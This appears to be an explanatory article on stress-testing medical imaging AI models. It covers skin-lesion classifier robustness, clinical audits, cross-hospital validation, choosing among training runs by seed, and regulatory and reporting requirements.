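### Skin-lesion classifiers as good as dermatologists

*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) applied several stress tests to models that distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles. Each model averaged the predictions of five networks. The models matched or exceeded dermatologists on standard measures.

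To test consistency, Young and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that the model detected about as many melanomas as dermatologists did. For photographs that clinics had sent to specialists for remote diagnosis, the threshold was a predicted probability of 20.9%. The table gives the main model's results, and its first three rows use these photographs.

| Stress test | Result |
|---|---|
| Several photographs of the same lesion from one visit | Decisions differed for 24 of 79 lesions (30%) |
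| Rotation, horizontal flip, changed brightness or contrast | Decisions changed for 16 of 101 lesions (16%) |
| Calibration | Expected accuracy 90.7%, actual accuracy 77.2% |
| Two skin conditions absent from training | Similar confidence to that on melanomas |

The second result surprised Young and colleagues because they had used the same alterations during training. Averaging the model's predictions over several altered copies of each image didn't raise its AUC. They also trained models that could decline to answer, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

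The median change in predicted probability after an alteration was only 0.014, so many of the changed decisions were probably for lesions with predicted probabilities near the threshold. The number of changed decisions also grows with the number of alterations tried, so a developer who wants to allow changes for at most 5% of lesions must also specify which alterations to test.

Young and colleagues propose three requirements for clinical use. A model should separate malignant from benign lesions well enough in the target population. It should be well calibrated and express uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. Its predictions should also withstand the variation in photographs in routine practice. They want developers to report calibration and robustness along with the usual accuracy figures.

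These tests are better evidence for rejecting models than for choosing among them. Young and colleagues obtained similar results with their other models, so picking a different one would probably not have solved the problem. Their patients were mostly older and white, so the results do not show how the models would perform on darker skin. The main datasets also contained only lesions with a final diagnosis of melanoma or mole.

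### From single tests to an audit

Also in 2021, Eche and colleagues proposed stress testing for radiology in *Toward Generalizability in the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. They suggest building the tests by modifying medical images or stratifying test datasets, and compare the role of stress tests to that of crash tests for cars. The comparison is optimistic because crash tests have an agreed procedure, whereas *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes that there is still no consensus on what stress testing should include.

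Radiologists have stress-tested the model that won a 2017 competition to estimate children's bone age from X-rays, according to Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests*. The model had matched radiologists on the standard test, but the stress tests led the researchers to question how it would perform in practice.

Liu and colleagues go further and propose an audit of the model together with the clinical work around it. The audit has five stages:

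1. *Scoping* defines the intended use and the intended effect on care.
2. *Mapping* lists what could go wrong, in the software and in the clinic.
3. *Artifact collection* gathers the model, its documentation, the relevant datasets and earlier test results.
4. *Testing* looks for errors and for the conditions in which they recur.
5. *Reflection* decides what to do about them.

During mapping, the auditors rank each risk by how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how easily staff would detect it. In an audit of a model that detects hip fractures, the auditors scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 each. These scores only help the auditors decide what to test first, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety.

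The testing stage starts with the known errors. When the auditors of the hip-fracture model reviewed its errors, they noticed many patients with abnormal bones or joints. They then labelled all such cases in the test data and found that the model's error rate on them was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. A suite that covered only age, sex and scanner type could have missed this. The audit also found that sensitivity (the share of fractures detected) fell at the alarm threshold chosen in advance, according to Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022).

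After the audit, a developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually cannot alter the model, but it can require a doctor to check the results, exclude certain patients or stop using it. Liu and colleagues also suggest hard-stop thresholds, minimum performance levels agreed in advance. If monitoring shows the model has fallen below one, the hospital withdraws it immediately. Hospitals do not need the model's code for most of this, as long as the developer lets them submit their own cases and see the answers.

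### Holding out each hospital in turn

A suite with one external hospital cannot show how much performance varies between hospitals. Internal–external cross-validation measures this variation using data from several hospitals. The team holds out one hospital, repeats the whole development procedure on the others, including any tuning, and tests the resulting model on the held-out hospital. It does this for every hospital and then trains a final model on all the data. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* used the same design, holding out each of five hospitals in turn.

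Suppose the AUCs at five held-out hospitals are 0.84, 0.83, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.73. Their mean is 0.80 and their standard deviation is 0.044. If AUCs are roughly normally distributed across hospitals, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital is

0.80 ± 2.78 × 0.044 × √(1 + 1/5),

or 0.67 to 0.93. The average looks good, but five hospitals are too few to rule out a poor result at the next one.

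The procedure resembles leave-one-domain-out validation, but the team uses the held-out scores to estimate how well its development procedure works at new hospitals, not to choose settings. Each time a hospital is held out, the team must choose settings using only the training hospitals.

The team can't use either procedure to choose between seeds, because both end by training a new model. If the training procedure is underspecified, the variation between hospitals also includes variation between runs. Repeating the cross-validation with several seeds would separate the two. To find out whether the final run is good, the team still needs data from outside its training hospitals.

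### Choosing among ten tied runs

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital group has trained ten runs of a pneumothorax detector on X-rays from its main hospital and wants to use one at several smaller hospitals. The runs tie on held-out X-rays from the main hospital. The group also has sets of labelled X-rays from two other hospitals, E and F. It will use the X-rays from E to choose a run and those from F to test the chosen run. Someone outside the development team keeps the X-rays from F until the test.

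Before scoring any run on E or F, the group's doctors write down what the model must do.

| Requirement | Type of test | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Detect pneumothorax at a new hospital in patients without a drain | Shifted and stratified | Sensitivity of 80% |
| Avoid needless alarms at a new hospital | Shifted | 90% of healthy patients cleared |
| Give the same answer after small changes in rotation or brightness | Contrastive | Same decision for 95% of X-rays |

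The doctors set these minimums by weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm. The developers then fix each run's alarm threshold using data from the main hospital. If they adjusted the threshold on F's X-rays, they would be using the test data for development.

The team now scores all ten runs on E, discards any that fail a requirement, and keeps the one with the highest sensitivity in patients without a drain. Suppose all ten pass, and their true sensitivities at E have a mean of 86% and a standard deviation of 3 points. With 200 such patients and independent sampling errors, the selected run would average a measured sensitivity of 92% and a true sensitivity of 89.6% at E. If true sensitivities at E and F have a correlation of 0.6 and the same mean and spread, the selected run's expected sensitivity at F is about 88%. The 92% overstates this partly because sampling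 error inflated the measurement at E and partly because some of the run's true advantage is specific to that hospital.

The team then stores the chosen model, its threshold and a written analysis plan, and the outside party runs the model once on the sealed data. Suppose it detects 176 of 200 cases (88%) among patients without a drain. The lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 84%, so the result supports a sensitivity above the required 80% but would not support a minimum of 85%. If the model's true sensitivity were 88%, the test would need about 820 patients with the condition to have an 80% chance of demonstrating at least 85%. The group should therefore decide the minimum and the size of the sealed set together.

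The team can't use E for this final test. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate run 5% of the time. If the team tests ten inadequate runs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Errors are usually correlated when runs are scored on the same patients, which lowers this chance, but it generally stays above 5%. Testing on new patients from E would remove the bias that comes from luck, but the result would still be biased because the team chose a run that suits E.

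The same problem arises if the chosen run fails at F and the team tries its second choice there, because F then becomes part of the selection. A team that wants to allow two attempts can plan ahead and give each a false-pass rate of 2.5%, which keeps the total at 5% or less. Otherwise, it needs data from another hospital to test the second choice.

### What a suite can miss

Developers can test only the shifts they think of. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (2026) argues that institutions often deploy AI systems in much more varied settings than developers validated them in, and that whether a model generalizes depends on the setting and the task. Even a long suite built in one country may omit conditions that matter in another. Reviewing errors, as the hip-fracture auditors did, can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but only if the test data contain them. Hospitals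 can reduce the remaining risk by using the model only in the conditions they tested and monitoring it after deployment.

Small subgroups give imprecise estimates. If a model detects all 20 cases in a subgroup, the one-sided 95% lower limit for its sensitivity is only 86%. It would have to detect 29 out of 29 to support a claim of at least 90%. Testing more subgroups also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent failure is 64% even if the model is equally good in every subgroup.

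Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup tests as a way to find possible problems, which auditors should confirm with more data. This works for an audit, but teams choosing among runs cannot always wait for more data. A reasonable compromise is to choose based on results for a few large subgroups and to collect more cases for the small ones before the sealed test. Requiring convincing evidence on every item would also reject good models. A model that meets ten requirements, with an independent 90% chance of demonstrating each, will pass all ten only about 35% of the time.

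Developers who know the suite can tune their models to it. Some tuning is legitimate, such as training a model on rotated photographs to make it less sensitive to rotation. Fitting the particular test images is harmful because it raises the score without a matching improvement on other patients. The maintainers of a public suite can publish its requirements and procedures while keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly. Hospitals can also test the model on their own cases, which the developer has never seen.

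A model that passes every test may still not help patients. A hip-fracture detector could identify fractures reliably without shortening the wait for surgery, perhaps because operating theatres are full. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, found external AUCs of 0.90 or higher in most of the studies it covered, but none of them had deployed a model prospectively in a live clinic. Measuring benefit requires a study of what happens to patients when doctors use the model. Running stress tests before such a study can prevent doctors from using a model with obvious faults.

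### How seed variance affects claims of superiority

Researchers also use test results to claim that a new method beats an old one. If they train each method only once, the difference may come from the random seeds. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how much seed variation raises the evidence needed for such a claim.

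They extended earlier work by Christodoulou and others, who estimated the probability that the method with the higher reported score is actually no better. That work had found a probability above 5% in 86% of medical-image classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers, without accounting for seeds. For segmentation, where the score measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, Sanchez and colleagues write the variance of the difference between methods A and B as

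SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here n is the number of test images, s is the standard deviation of a method's scores across images, and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. The new terms δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations across seeds. A larger test set reduces the first part of the variance but leaves the seed terms unchanged.

The next table applies this formula with their estimates of s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01 (one point on a 100-point scale).

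| Test images | Lead needed, ignoring seeds | Lead needed, with seeds | Chance that a 1-point lead is false, with seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 points | 24% |

A one-point lead is weak evidence no matter how many images researchers test on. For classification, Sanchez and colleagues found that with fewer than 300 test cases, even a 6-point lead in accuracy would have more than a 5% chance of being false.

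The remedy is to train more runs of each method. Averaging ten runs per method cuts the seed variance to a tenth, and with unlimited test images a lead of 0.7 points would then be enough.

The simulation may overstate the problem. Sanchez and colleagues took their value of δ from studies with small test sets, some with fewer than 100 cases. Jordan's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that much of the variation between seeds' scores can come from the finite test set, so δ may include sampling error that the formula already counts in its first part. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that seed variance would probably be smaller on larger test sets, though it could remain large within subgroups. They present the work as a reason for further research and advise against basing decisions on it.

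The seed terms also matter less to a hospital than to a researcher. A researcher who recommends a method makes a claim about models that other people will train with new seeds. A hospital choosing between two finished models will deploy one of them as is, so it needs to know only which is better on its patients.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring stress tests by law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their use. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Article 9 requires them to test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. The Act does not prescribe a particular suite or a minimum score.

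These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In the original Act, this category included many medical devices.

In the United States, a developer must define a medical device's intended use. According to Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance quoted by Liu and colleagues, this should include the intended patient population. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends validating the device on data independent of the development data and reporting performance for relevant subgroups. FDA guidance does not bind developers, who can propose another way to show that a device is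 safe and effective.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. It covers how researchers built and tuned a model, how it performed overall and in key subgroups, and any differences in performance they examined between hospitals or other clusters. A paper can follow the checklist and still describe a bad model, because the checklist concerns only the reporting. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the quality of such a study. It has separate questions about model development and evaluation, so a reader can conclude that a team built its model well but tested it badly, or the reverse.

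None of these four documents requires a developer to train several runs and choose among them by stress tests. Their performance tests concern the model the developer submits or the researcher reports. A developer could therefore pick one of ten tied runs by its in-distribution score, test only that run, and comply. If that run failed, the test would not show whether one of the other nine would have passed.
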